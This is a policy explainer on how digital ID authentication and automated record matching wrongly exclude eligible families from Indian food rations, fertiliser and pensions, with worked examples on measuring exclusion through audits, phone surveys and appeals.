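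Dashboards often hide exclusion because they show the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose 10,000 families in a district are entitled to subsidised grain. Of these, 9,500 are on the list, 9,100 have a linked ID and 8,900 come to a shop this month. The fingerprint scanner accepts 97 percent of those who come, or 8,633 families. The dashboard shows 97 percent, but 1,367 families (almost 14 percent) get no grain. If the 267 rejected families have worn fingerprints and stop coming, next month's success rate will be close to 100 percent.

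A ministry can also mistake a fall in payments for fraud prevented. Suppose a scheme paid $10 a month to each of 10,000 names, and the number fell to 9,200 after it introduced fingerprint checks. The ministry may announce that it is saving $8,000 a month. If officials then visit 100 of the missing 800 and find 30 genuine families, about 240 families in all have lost their payments. Those families are losing about $2,400 a month, and the saving from false claims is about $5,600.

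Few people who are shut out complain. India's public distribution system sells subsidised grain to hundreds of millions of people, and by one estimate 32 percent of the grain never reaches them. Yet the system registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016, according to *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021).

### From enrolment to collection

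An Indian family with a ration card collects its grain each month from a licensed dealer. The family can lose its ration at any step in this process.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the agency's data show |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Nobody adds the family to the list | Nothing |
| Linking | The card has no Aadhaar number, or the wrong one | A blank or mismatched entry |
| Delivery | The shop is closed or has no grain | A delivery record, which may be false |
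| Authentication | The scanner rejects a worn fingerprint, or the connection fails | A failed attempt, if the device saves it |
| Handover | The dealer records 25 kg and hands over 20 | A successful sale of 25 kg |
| Next month | The family doesn't come back | No sale, as if the family had moved away |

A cash transfer can fail in similar ways. If a bank returns a payment because the account is closed, the agency knows the payment failed, but a payment into a stranger's account looks successful.

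### The Jharkhand experiment

The best evidence on authentication comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), which reports an experiment covering about 15 million people in the Indian state of Jharkhand. A lottery decided which subdistricts' ration shops would be first to check customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, and the researchers compared those subdistricts with ones that started later.

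According to the study's 2020 working paper, fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that the government sends out but beneficiaries never receive. The checks slightly raised the average family's cost of collecting its ration. People who had not registered an Aadhaar number beforehand received about 10 percent less.

A fingerprint scan shows who came to the shop, but not how much grain they took home. As long as the government sends a shop its full allotment every month, a dealer can scan a customer's finger, hand over less grain than the customer is owed, and sell the rest.

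In 2017 the state began using the electronic sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced the next delivery accordingly. Leakage then fell sharply, but beneficiaries also received significantly less. Over the course of the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point. The evidence on this stock reconciliation is weaker than that on fingerprints, because where it started was not chosen by lottery.

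Reconciliation, in which the state deducts the stock a shop should still have from its next delivery, can hurt families. In an invented example, a shop receives 10,000 kg a month and records sales of 9,000 kg. After five months its records show 5,000 kg left, so the state sends only 5,000 kg. If the dealer has already sold the surplus illegally, customers who need 9,000 kg will find only 5,000 kg. The state could avoid this by counting the actual stock on an announced date and reconciling only from then on. It would have to pursue the dealer separately for the earlier losses.

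### The case for authentication, and the reply

Without any check, a dealer can invent customers or collect grain on a dead person's card. Officials also need a trustworthy record of sales to reconcile stocks, and in Jharkhand they got it from authentication.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors call Muralidharan et al.'s summary of their findings misleading and argue that the short-lived reconciliation doesn't change their own diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and his co-authors defended their interpretation.

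The experiment supports Drèze's side on fingerprint checks without reconciliation, since some families lost food and leakage didn't fall. The government has a better argument when reconciliation is added, but reconciliation doesn't require dealers to turn away everyone a scanner rejects. A dealer could serve them, record the sale as unverified and let officials check it later.

The cost of serving customers whom the scanner rejects would depend on how many are impostors. Suppose the scanner rejects 300 of 10,000 customers in a month, of whom 200 are genuine, and each ration is worth $10. Serving all 300 would lose $1,000 to fraud and keep 200 families from going without rations, or $5 per family. Dealers would soon learn to record false sales as unverified, so officials should visit any shop with an unusually high share of unverified sales.

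### Face recognition for nutrition rations

Since July 2025, India has required face recognition for the food packets that pregnant women, new mothers and young children take home from village nutrition centres. A worker uses a phone to photograph the recipient, or the mother if the recipient is a small child, and software compares the picture with one on record. Worn fingerprints no longer matter, but an old photograph, a cheap camera or a weak signal can make the check fail, and a mother who is ill can't easily send a neighbour to collect the food.

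There seem to be no published figures on how often the face check rejects the right person. Uttar Pradesh provides these rations to about 15.6 million people, according to Prokerala's *From ration distribution to digital monitoring*. If the check wrongly rejected even 2 percent of them, it would turn away 312,000 people a month.

Poshan Tracker, the government's app for these centres, had 89.3 million people registered in May 2026. Prokerala's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026) reports that about 55 million of them had received food for at least 15 days. The other 34 million or so (38 percent) may include families that moved away, children who rarely attend, people whose centre had no food and people who failed a check. Officials could visit a few hundred of them to find out which explanations matter most.

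A high rate of identity verification is weak evidence that people are getting food. Kesharwani (2026) reports in *Anganwadis* that Aadhaar verification at anganwadi centres in Madhya Pradesh reached 99.93 percent while the share of people getting supplementary food fell.

### Farmer IDs and fertiliser in Madhya Pradesh

Madhya Pradesh also uses digital ID to ration subsidised fertiliser. Its e-VIKAS portal, which went statewide in April 2026, matches a farmer's ID to land and crop records, applies allocation rules and issues a token for a shop. The farmer confirms the booking with a one-time password, has 72 hours to collect the fertiliser and can buy at most 50 bags a month, according to Free Press Journal's *MP Farmers To Receive Fertiliser Based On Land & Crop Requirements*.

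*Digitisation rush* (Shagun 2026), a Down To Earth magazine article, describes an October morning at a village internet centre. The operator took 55 minutes to get the first fertiliser token because the portal kept freezing and stock vanished within minutes. Ram Bharose Damle, a 70-year-old with one acre of land, had spent about two hours there on each of five days. The portal finally offered him a 50 kg bag at a shop 35 to 40 km away. If a farmer lets such a token expire, the record will look the same as if he hadn't needed the fertiliser.

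Official figures miss this kind of trouble. The newspaper Nai Dunia reported that by the end of November, farmers in Jabalpur district had booked 287,000 tokens and the system had distributed 95,049 tonnes, but neither number includes anyone who tried to book and failed. Prokerala's *Madhya Pradesh CM directs collectors to ensure uninterrupted fertiliser supply to farmers* (2026) reports that the state's agriculture secretary told a meeting on November 4 that there was no problem with fertiliser supplies. The warehouses could have had enough fertiliser even if Damle went home without any.

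The government had already suspended the tokens in July, after thousands of farmers marched on the state capital, and set up a committee to review the system, according to The Pioneer's *MP* (2026). The Hitavada's *Why must we stand in queues everywhere?* (2026) reports that the protesters said most farmers lacked the education or the smartphones to use the system. By October farmers were booking tokens again.

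The state's ruling party defends the tokens as a measure against black marketing, according to Free Press Journal's *Fertiliser E-Token Row Sparks BJP-Congress Political Clash In Jhabua* (2026). That aim is reasonable because dealers can resell subsidised fertiliser at a profit. But Free Press Journal's *Hundreds Of Farmers In Jobat Protest Over Fertiliser Shortage* (2026) reports that farmers in the town of Jobat alleged that technically skilled people were booking several tokens each. If so, the portal moved some of the abuse online.

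Prokerala's *CM Yadav urges MP farmers to register digital IDs* (2026) reports that officials began going door to door to register farmers for IDs on August 20. The token system had gone statewide more than four months earlier, and this order made exclusion more likely. An agency should register people first and keep the old way of buying open until it has visited those not yet registered.

The 104.1 million farmer IDs issued so far in India cover about 77 percent of operational landholdings, according to Indiagri. Tenant farmers may have no land record to link to an ID. Each state decides whether to admit them to the registry, according to a government answer in Parliament.

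The central government is nevertheless introducing a similar booking system in phases. The Pioneer's *Govt expands digital fertiliser tracking system to link farmers* (2026) reports that earlier pilots had exposed gaps in land and crop records. Officials plan to study the difference between what farmers request and what they buy. They should phone some of the farmers who bought less than they requested before concluding that those farmers needed less.

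### Reconciling payments and logging failures

An agency can start with records it already holds. For each village, it can compare the number of people due a payment with the number of payments sent and the number collected. Suppose 50,000 people were due a payment, the agency sent 49,000 payments, and people collected 46,500 of them. Staff would then need to find out why 1,000 payments weren't sent and ask 2,500 people why they didn't collect theirs. They should start with the villages where the gaps are unusually large.

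This comparison can't detect false collection records or errors in the list itself. If the state has wrongly cancelled a family's card, as happened in Telangana, the list no longer shows that the family is owed anything. The agency should therefore also use a copy of the list from before the last round of cancellations.

Devices should save every failed attempt, including dropped connections and passwords that never arrive. If a scanner is offline, the dealer can write the card number in a paper register. The agency then needs to count people as well as attempts, because the same monthly failure rate can affect families very differently. Suppose a scanner rejects 2 percent of families each month. If the failures are random, about 22 percent of families miss at least one ration in a year (1 − 0.98¹²), but few miss several. If the same families fail every time, they get nothing all year and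 urgently need another way to collect their rations.

### Surveying people who were never listed

Families who were never enrolled don't appear in payment records or failure logs. To find them, interviewers have to choose villages at random, map every household in them and visit a random selection. They assess whether each household qualifies under the benefit's rules and only then check whether it is enrolled.

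Suppose interviewers visit 20 households in each of 20 villages. Of the 400, 120 are entitled to the benefit, and 24 of those aren't on the list, or 20 percent. Families in the same village often share the same problem, such as a clerk who never came, so 120 families from 20 villages are less informative than 120 from all over the district. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample by a "design effect":

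1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of entitled families per village and ρ measures how alike families in a village are. With m = 6 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.25. The 120 families therefore give the same precision as a simple random sample of 96, and the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. At ten visits a day, the survey takes 40 staff days plus travel and mapping, so most districts could do it only once a year.

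A cheaper method is to compare the ration list with another organisation's list. If a clinic knows of 400 poor families and 340 of them are on the ration list, the ration list covers 85 percent of that group. Coverage of all poor families is probably lower, because families who never reach a clinic may not reach a ration office either.

### Telling officials that farmers will get a call

Phone calls can also change how officials behave. In May 2018, the state of Telangana began giving $0.9 billion to 5.7 million farmers, in cheques worth $55 per acre. Local agricultural officers handed them out at one meeting in each village. A farmer who missed the meeting had to get signed approval from two officials and collect the cheque from an office.

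Muralidharan and colleagues randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers. The state's agriculture commissioner told these officers by video that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers, and that their supervisors would see the results. The other officers did not get this message. The researchers used bank records to see which farmers had cashed their cheques, so the study's results include farmers without phones.

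In the comparison areas, 83 percent of farmers eventually got their money, and 69 percent got it before the monsoon, when they needed it for seed and fertiliser. The announcement raised the first figure by 1.3 percentage points and the second by 2.4. It reduced the number of farmers who got nothing by 7.8 percent, so 17,771 more people were paid. The share who cashed their cheques rose most among farmers with the least land, by 2.2 points.

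The calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. They led to about $1 million in extra payments, so the total cost was about $36,000, or $2 per additional farmer paid.

Officers appear to have worked harder because they expected scrutiny. By the time officers received their performance reports, farmers had cashed 95 percent of the cheques they would ever cash. An agency that delivered reports sooner might achieve more, because officers could use them to find the farmers they had missed.

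The effect was still modest, and about one farmer in six got nothing even where officers expected the calls. Telangana is also relatively well run, and its government badly wanted the programme to succeed before an election. Officers elsewhere may ignore the calls if they don't expect their superiors to read the results.

The calls were less reliable as evidence against particular officers. Farmers' answers matched the bank records 88.6 percent of the time. In simulations by Muralidharan and colleagues, phone and bank data agreed 78 percent of the time with the smallest sample per subdistrict and 94 percent with the largest. The researchers consider a single round of calls good enough for deciding which officers to push harder, but perhaps not for disciplining anyone.

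### A monthly phone survey for one district

Suppose a district has 200,000 families on its ration list and wants to know how many got no ration last month. If officials expect about 10 percent and want a margin of error of 3 points, the earlier formula gives 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² = 384 completed calls, so they aim for 400.

In Telangana, 61 percent of farmers had a phone number on file, and the call centre completed interviews with 47.8 percent of those it tried to call. At the same rates, the district needs 837 phone numbers to complete about 400 interviews, so it draws 1,372 families at random from the whole list. Drawing only from families who collected a ration would miss those the system shut out.

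The caller asks whether the family got its ration, how many kilograms it received, how many trips it made and whether anyone demanded money. In Telangana, such calls took four minutes on average. With two more minutes for notes, 400 interviews take 40 hours. If the other 437 phone numbers each take six one-minute attempts, they add 44 hours. At six hours a day, the work takes 14 staff days.

Callers should watch for a phone number listed for many families, since it may belong to the dealer. They should also promise not to tell the dealer who complained.

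A phone survey could miss half the sample. Of the 1,372 families, 535 have no number on file. If 18 percent of the other 837 families' numbers are dead or otherwise unreachable, as in Telangana, the survey would miss another 151 families. Togo's phone records missed households without phones in the same way. The missed families also can't receive a one-time password, so they may well be worse off than the families who answer.

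An official therefore visits 60 of the 686, chosen at random. At ten visits a day, this takes six days and brings the total to 20 staff days, or one full-time employee. Suppose 32 of the 400 families reached by phone (8 percent) and 12 of the 60 visited (20 percent) got no ration. Because each group represents half the list, the estimate for the district is 14 percent, or 28,000 families. The estimate from the phone survey alone would have been 16,000.

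With only 60 visits, the combined margin of error is about 5 points. Pooling three months of results reduces it to 3. This calculation assumes that families who hung up or refused to answer resemble those who finished the call, which may not be true.

Officials should follow up all 44 families who report getting nothing, though some will have misremembered. If only 3 percent of families who got a ration say on the phone that they didn't, they account for about 11 of the 32 reports. Staff should therefore compare each report with the shop's sales records and visit the family if the two disagree, because the sales record may be false.

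The district also needs a rule for detecting a new fault. If the phone figure is normally 8 percent, officials could investigate whenever it reaches 11 percent, or 44 of the 400. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about one month in 50. If the true figure rose to 13 percent, officials would have about a 90 percent chance of noticing the rise in the first month.

An alarm for sudden changes can make a bad average seem acceptable, so the district should also set a target, such as cutting the combined 14 percent to below 5 percent within a year, and publish its progress.

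### Could an AI voice agent make the calls?

Telangana's call centre tried automated calls in 2018 but dropped them because they recorded so many answers wrongly. AI voice agents can now hold a conversation, but no one seems to have published a test of one in a survey like this. They may still misunderstand answers, since the best speech recognition system in the earlier test on Indian farmers' recordings got a third of Telugu words wrong.

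An agency could start by having software dial the numbers and transfer each answered call to a human caller. This would save most of the 44 hours spent on failed calls without relying on software to interpret what people say.

If the agent also conducts the interviews, its most harmful mistake is to record "we got nothing" as "we got it". Each month, a person who speaks the local language should listen to 100 randomly chosen calls that the agent recorded as successful collections. Even if all 100 are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 3 percent, which would mean about 11 missed failures among 368 such calls.

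For the first few months, the agency should also randomly assign phone numbers to the agent or to human callers. If older people hang up on the agent more often, its results will cover fewer of them. People may also be more or less willing to tell a machine that a dealer cheated them. With 400 completed calls in each group, the comparison can reveal a difference of about four percentage points in the share reporting no ration.

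Scammers can make similar calls, so the agent should never ask for a password or an ID number, and the agency should announce on local radio which number it will call from. If someone says their family has no food, the agent should transfer them to a person. The company that runs the payment system shouldn't also run the calls, because it would be collecting evidence of its own failures.

Although calls are cheap, a much larger phone survey could not replace the visits, because it would still leave out the half of the list that nobody can reach by phone. With 10,000 completed calls, the margin of error would fall to about half a percentage point, but the survey would still put the share of families without a ration at 8 percent instead of 14.

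## Notice, appeals and restoring benefits

A phone survey can find families who got no ration because a scanner or a portal failed. Other families get nothing because an official cancelled their benefit after software found a record that counted against them in another database. In the Indian state of Telangana, many poor families never learned why their benefit was cancelled, and some who did still couldn't get it restored.

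### How record matching builds a profile

Telangana's police first used a record-matching system called Samagra Vedika in 2016 to build profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). The system searches up to 30 government databases for signs that a family owns a four-wheeled vehicle, runs a business or includes someone with a regular job, any of which disqualifies the family from having a ration card.

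The databases have no ID number in common, and clerks spell the same name in many ways. Amnesty International describes three steps that matching software typically takes to deal with this.

1. It cleans the entries and groups those that might match, for example by district. Telangana had 380 million records, and comparing each one with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons.
2. Within each group, it scores every pair of records by how similar the names, addresses and other details are. A pair that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a match.
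3. It gathers the matching records into one profile. If it links a man to a stranger's record by mistake, the profile may also take in the stranger's house and job.

Every database in Telangana had names and addresses, but only some had birth dates or fathers' names. Suppose a city has 2 million men, and one in 1,000, or 2,000 men, has a name close to "Syed Ali". If one in 100 of those lives in the right area, software that uses only name and area could match any of about 20 men. Adding a birth year that one man in 50 shares would reduce this to fewer than one on average.

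### A rickshaw puller and another man's car

Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her ration card in 2016. She applied for a new one, and the state refused it four years later on the grounds that her husband, Syed Ali, owned a car. He pulled a rickshaw and was dying of cancer at the time, but the software had matched him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

The charity ASEEM helped Bee trace the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake but refused her again, this time because of her family's income. The Pulitzer Center found that this reason was wrong too. By January 2024 she had been without rations for more than seven years.

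Officials could overrule the software, but only if they supplied reasons and evidence. Officials in several states said they simply reject anyone the software marks as rich, because people hide their wealth, according to *A poor woman is declared rich* by The Reporters' Collective. No official visited Bee's home, where she shares three rooms with 12 relatives.

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and refused 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these cancellations and refusals, because the state began using it only in 2016, and the state hasn't published how many the system did cause.

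### Why a small error rate can mean many wrong flags

Suppose a state has 5 million households and 100,000 of them own cars. Matching software correctly flags 90 percent of the car owners, or 90,000, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 4.9 million, or 49,000. Of the 139,000 flagged households, about 35 percent don't own a car. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 98.8 percent accuracy, because the software is right about 4.94 million of the 5 million households.

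The errors mount up because there are 49 times as many households without cars as with them. A higher threshold requires the records to be more alike before they count as a match, so it reduces false matches but misses more car owners:

| Threshold | Car owners found | Households wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 49,000 | 35% |
| High | 70,000 | 4,900 | 7% |

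The high threshold keeps 44,100 poor families from being wrongly cut off, but it also lets 20,000 car owners keep their rations. It is the better choice unless catching one car owner matters more than protecting about two poor families. Amnesty International warns that a government has a reason to choose the low threshold, because it needs to find enough fraud to justify paying for the software.

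Telangana said that its system linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases. The share of flags that are wrong depends on what "cases" means. If it means flags, fewer than one flag in 20 is wrong. If it means households without a car, a 5 percent error rate in the example would produce 245,000 wrong flags, or 73 percent of all flags.

In *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (South First, 2024), Jayesh Ranjan, the state's senior IT official, also said that the system filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications. That figure does not show how many genuine applications it also filtered out. He said the investigation had found only one wrongly excluded applicant, and that staff check such cases individually.

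### What the Supreme Court ordered and what the state found

S Q Masood, an activist with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations. The High Court dismissed his case because the state had lifted its COVID-19 lockdown. He appealed, and on April 27, 2022, the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), directed Telangana to carry out field verification of all the cancelled cards, which it put at 1.9 million. It also ordered the state to consider complaints without undue delay and its chief secretary to explain in an affidavit what checks preceded the cancellations.

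Deccan Herald reports that the state's lawyer argued the cancellations were part of a national exercise, and that the court heard officials had applied 17 criteria. Families who had lost their cards had to apply for new ones. The judges told the state that it could not cancel cards before verification, according to Chowdhury's *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (2022).

The published figures count applications, so the state seems to have waited for families to apply instead of checking every card. It received 491,899 applications. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. No later figures seem to be public.

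The Pulitzer Center concludes that officials wrongly cancelled at least 7.5 percent of the cards, but applicants aren't a random sample of the families who lost cards. If 7.5 percent of all applications were valid and no other family had a valid claim, about 37,000 families, or 2 percent, would have wrongly lost their cards. If officials wrongly cancelled 7.5 percent of all 1.9 million cards, the total would be about 143,000. Even that could be too low, because officials may have refused other eligible applicants, as they refused Bee.

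In November 2023, the High Court found that two of the women who had sued were eligible, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. Telangana has since added more human checks, though in January 2024 it was still using Samagra Vedika for new applications. A year later it took a draft list of 668,000 families to village and neighbourhood meetings, where people could object, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1*. Officials also began checking new applications door to door, the newspaper reports in *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*.

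The state has also changed how it removes people. Hyderabad News Hunt's *76,842 ration cards to be cancelled after ground-level verification* describes a six-month field inquiry, before the removals, into people who hadn't collected their rations. By July 2026 more than 10.5 million families had cards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug* (2026). There seems to be no count of how many of these families had lost a card in the earlier cancellations.

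### Checking a sample before a mass cancellation

India may soon repeat the exercise nationally. In November 2026 the central government was preparing to remove people with cars, air conditioners or government jobs from its free grain scheme, Andhrajyothy reports. States had already removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025. A parliamentary committee noted in July 2026 that the government had identified another 29.1 million "suspect" beneficiaries, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. There are 205 million ration cards, so a false-match rate of 1 percent could affect about 2 million families.

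A state can estimate the damage before it cancels anything. If it expects about 10 percent of the flags to be wrong and wants the true figure to within two percentage points, the earlier formula gives

3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² = 864 field checks

At ten a day, the visits take 86 staff days. If each staff day costs $20, an invented figure, the whole check costs about $1,700. If 35 percent of the flags were wrong, as in the car example, the visitors would find about 300 families without cars, and the state would know it had to stop.

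The visitors should choose families at random from the flagged list and record the reason for each flag. If 864 visits were spread evenly over 17 criteria, each criterion would get about 51. That is too few for precise rates but enough to show whether one criterion is much worse than the others. A state should also keep a separate count of families it can't find, since an empty house doesn't prove fraud.

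The sample only provides an estimate of the list's error rate. It doesn't identify the other wrongly flagged families, so someone still has to check each case before cancelling benefits. In the car example, visiting all 139,000 flagged households would take 13,900 staff days, or 63 people working for a year. A state that can't spare 63 people can spread the visits over a longer period and cancel benefits more slowly.

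Officially, India already works this way. The food ministry told Parliament that a national dashboard flags people and that states check in the field before deciding whether to remove them, according to the Lok Sabha's *Aadhaar Based e-KYC* (2025). The parliamentary committee also wanted deadlines for verification drives. Tight deadlines could lead officials to complete the paperwork without checking in the field, so the ministry should revisit a random sample of the families that states have removed.

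### Haryana's Family ID

In September 2022, 102-year-old Dhuli Chand rode through the town of Rohtak in a mock wedding procession to prove to officials that he was alive. The northern Indian state of Haryana had stopped his monthly pension of 2,750 rupees ($33) six months earlier because its records listed him as dead. His grandson said the family had been to district offices at least ten times and had complained on the chief minister's website, according to the Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024). Officials restored the pension after the procession.

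The death entry was in Haryana's Family ID database, which gives each family an eight-digit number and links its members to tax, property, electricity and death records. When the records aren't enough to determine a family's income, five local people on a committee, including a student and a computer operator, each estimate it. "Logic-based artificial intelligence" then produces the final figure, according to the government's reply in the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023). The state hasn't explained how this logic works. The database credited one nine-year-old girl with an income of 600,000 rupees a year, and her grandmother lost her widow's pension.

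In August 2023 Haryana's chief minister admitted that 44,050 (70 percent) of the 63,353 people whose old-age pensions had stopped because of Family ID data were eligible. Telangana's figure was 7.5 percent, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Haryana's covers pensions and Telangana's covers only families who applied to get a ration card back.

Another table, from a separate reply in the Haryana Assembly, shows how an agency could have caught part of the problem without any visits. In 2022–23 the state stopped 35,535 pensions in Yamunanagar district and an average of about 870 in each of the other 21 districts. It later restored 92 percent of those in Yamunanagar. If the software had paused whenever a district's cancellations reached, say, three times the average, someone could have checked the data before the cancellations went ahead.

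Some death entries are correct. A Haryana table on NeVA, an online platform for India's legislatures, lists 88,807 pensions that officials stopped after finding the pensioner in the national death records. The state has about 2 million old-age pensioners, so if 4 percent die each year, it should expect about 80,000 deaths. The state has to check for deaths, but it also has to confirm that it has the right person before it stops a pension.

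The numbers from neighbouring Rajasthan look less plausible. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that in 2023–24 the state cancelled about 1.3 million of some 9 million pensions, citing death or migration. It also reports that officials said automated processes had made 95 percent of the decisions to declare someone dead. A backlog of old deaths could explain part of this, but before a state cancels 14 percent of its pensions in one year, it should visit a sample of the people affected.

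Haryana has improved one safeguard. According to Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026), Chief Minister Nayab Singh Saini said in February 2026 that about 130,000 pensions with discrepancies would continue while officials checked them, but opposition parties said the state had stopped many pensions. Saini asked how the number of pensioners could have risen if the state had cut pensions, but it could rise if new pensioners outnumbered those who lost theirs.

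Four months later the state gave pensioners 30 days to verify their date of birth or lose their pension, according to Punjab Kesari's *पेंशनधारकों के लिए बड़ी खबर* (2026). In July the state began letting people without the required documents prove their age in other ways, Punjab Kesari reports. In September the newspaper described another living man, aged 80, whose pension had stopped because the state's records gave a date of death for him.

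### The parts of recourse and what they cost

An agency needs to provide eight things for recourse to work for poor people. Suppose it plans to cancel 10,000 food rations worth $6 a month each, although 2,000 of the families are entitled to them. An ordinary official costs $20 a day and a senior one $40. These figures are all invented.

| Part of recourse | What the agency does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
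| Notice | Sends each family the reason and the data behind it | $5,000, at 50 cents each |
| Benefits during review | Keeps supplying food for two months | $96,000 for the 8,000 families not entitled |
| A place to complain in person | Gives 3,000 people 20 minutes each at a desk | $2,500 |
| Burden of proof on the agency | Visits every family before cancelling | $20,000 |
| Power to overrule the software | Has a senior official spend half an hour on each of 1,000 disputes | $2,500 |
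| A deadline | Continues the ration if a review runs late | $4,800, if 800 families not entitled get an extra month |
| Back payment | Repays 200 families who lost four months' food anyway | $4,800 |
| Correction of the source database | Spends half an hour on each of 2,000 wrong entries | $2,500 |

The total is about $138,000. Cancelling the other 8,000 rations saves $48,000 a month, which covers the cost of the safeguards in less than three months. Most of that cost is food for families who turn out not to be entitled, and an agency can reduce it by reviewing cases faster. If it can visit only 500 families a month, it should send only 500 notices a month, so that nobody waits long for a decision.

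A good notice to Bee's family would have read: "Our records show that Syed Ali owns a car with this registration number. Your ration continues. If the car isn't yours, tell the ration office by this date." Bee could have disputed the record the next day. The registration number is enough to identify the car, and leaving out the real owner's address protects his privacy. For people who can't read, the agency can make a voice call in the local language and have a village health worker explain the letter.

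Putting the burden of proof on the agency spares people demands that they can't meet. The family of the nine-year-old "earner" needed an income certificate to correct their Family ID, but the office that issued the certificates required the Family ID first. Haryana also approved a married father of two for a pension meant for unmarried people. Officials asked for a marriage certificate to correct the mistake, although his wife was already in the Family ID, according to The Tribune's *Pension predicament*. If someone recorded as dead comes to the office with an ID card, the official there should be able to restart the pension that day.

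People shouldn't have to meet a politician to get a decision overruled. The Tribune reports that in September 2022 Haryana's chief minister personally handed 2,500 rupees to a woman at a public hearing after her pension had stopped. A district official with the same power to overrule decisions could have helped hundreds of people.

People often overlook the last item in the table. Ram Chander and his wife, also recorded as dead in Haryana, got their status changed to "alive" in the Family ID database in July 2022, but another government database still listed them as dead. Their pensions restarted about six months after they had stopped. The agency should send each correction to every database that copied the error, and keep a record that the software can't overwrite. For Bee's family, the agency would record that Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali are different people. Otherwise, the next monthly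 match could flag the family again.

Back payment is cheap compared with the harm. At the prices the Pulitzer Center gives, 12 kg of subsidised rice saved Bee's household about $5.60 a month, so seven years of back payment would come to about $470.

### Do appeals make up for a crude model?

Some officials accept a crude model because they expect appeals to correct its mistakes, as the designers of Kenya's premium model did. There is some sense in this. People know more about their own lives than any database does, and a real car owner may not bother to appeal. But for appeals to correct most mistakes, most of the people wrongly removed have to appeal, and officials have to decide their cases promptly and correctly. The share of mistakes that appeals correct is

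share who appeal × share decided in time × share decided correctly

In Telangana, 26 percent of the families who had lost cards applied for verification, and the state had processed 42 percent of the applications by July 2022. If wrongly removed families applied as often as everyone else, verification could have corrected at most 11 percent of the mistakes by then (0.26 × 0.42), even if every decision was correct. Masood told South First that, according to the state's affidavit, about half of the families had applied again. That would raise the maximum to 21 percent. If every wrongly removed family had applied, the maximum would still be only 42 percent.

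Haryana offers a rough comparison between waiting for complaints and looking for mistakes. In December 2022 it stopped the ration cards of 960,235 families, then reissued 130,068 (14 percent) to families who asked for a new check. The state's data department rechecked pensions itself, and officials restored 65 percent of those they had stopped, or 50 percent excluding Yamunanagar district. The gap is large enough to suggest that many wrongly removed families never asked for a check, although the ration decisions may simply have contained fewer mistakes.

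People can reasonably decide not to appeal, as with the $10 ration in the earlier example. Ten trips like those of Chand's family, again at $3 each, would cost as much as five months of Bee's rice. At Telangana's 7.5 percent approval rate, an appeal would be worthwhile only if the family stood to gain more than $400 ($30 ÷ 0.075), or almost six years of rice. A family that is entitled to the benefit should have a better chance than that, but Bee's experience would give her neighbours little reason to believe it.

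Haryana's official way to challenge a decision was through two online portals. Bee had help from a charity and lawyers, and Chand had relatives who could organise a procession and attract reporters. Nobody seems to have compared the families who appealed with those who didn't. An agency could make that comparison by visiting 400 randomly chosen families who lost a benefit and never complained, which would take 40 staff days. In Telangana, about 1.4 million families didn't apply for verification, so if even 1% of the decisions about them were wrong, 14,000 families would be affected.

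### When is a complaint resolved?

India's central government has an online complaints system called CPGRAMS. It received 1,520,576 complaints between January 1 and July 15, 2026, and central ministries took an average of 13 days to dispose of each one, according to ANI's *CPGRAMS Crosses 15.2 Lakh Grievances* (2026). Guidelines issued in 2024 cut the time limit from 30 days to 21.

Since May 30, people have also been able to complain by speaking to an AI chatbot, Samadhan Didi, in 22 languages. It helps them give the necessary details, then chooses the ministry and category so the complaint reaches the right official. This is a sensible job for software because a person still decides the complaint, and a wrong choice of ministry is easy to correct if someone notices it. Taking complaints by voice could also help people who can't write. But the chatbot had been running for less than seven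 weeks when the count ended, so it can't explain much of the 13-day average.

A complaint counts as disposed of when an official closes it, whether by restoring a pension, rejecting the claim or telling the person to ask another department. The ministry's reply to Parliament gave no figure for complaints upheld. The 13-day average also covers only central ministries, while state officials made the decisions that harmed Bee and Chand.

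An average that covers only closed complaints can also leave out the slowest ones. Suppose officials close 90 complaints in five days each, and another ten have been open for 100 days. The average for closed complaints is five days, but the average wait so far across all 100 is 14.5 days. An agency should therefore publish the number and age of open complaints next to the average.

To estimate the share of people who got what they were owed, the agency could phone 400 people chosen at random from those whose complaints it closed. At five minutes each, the calls would take about 33 hours, and the estimate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Callers should ask whether the benefit has restarted and whether people have received the benefits for the months they missed, then compare the answers with payment records. As in the ration survey, they should count unreachable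 people separately.

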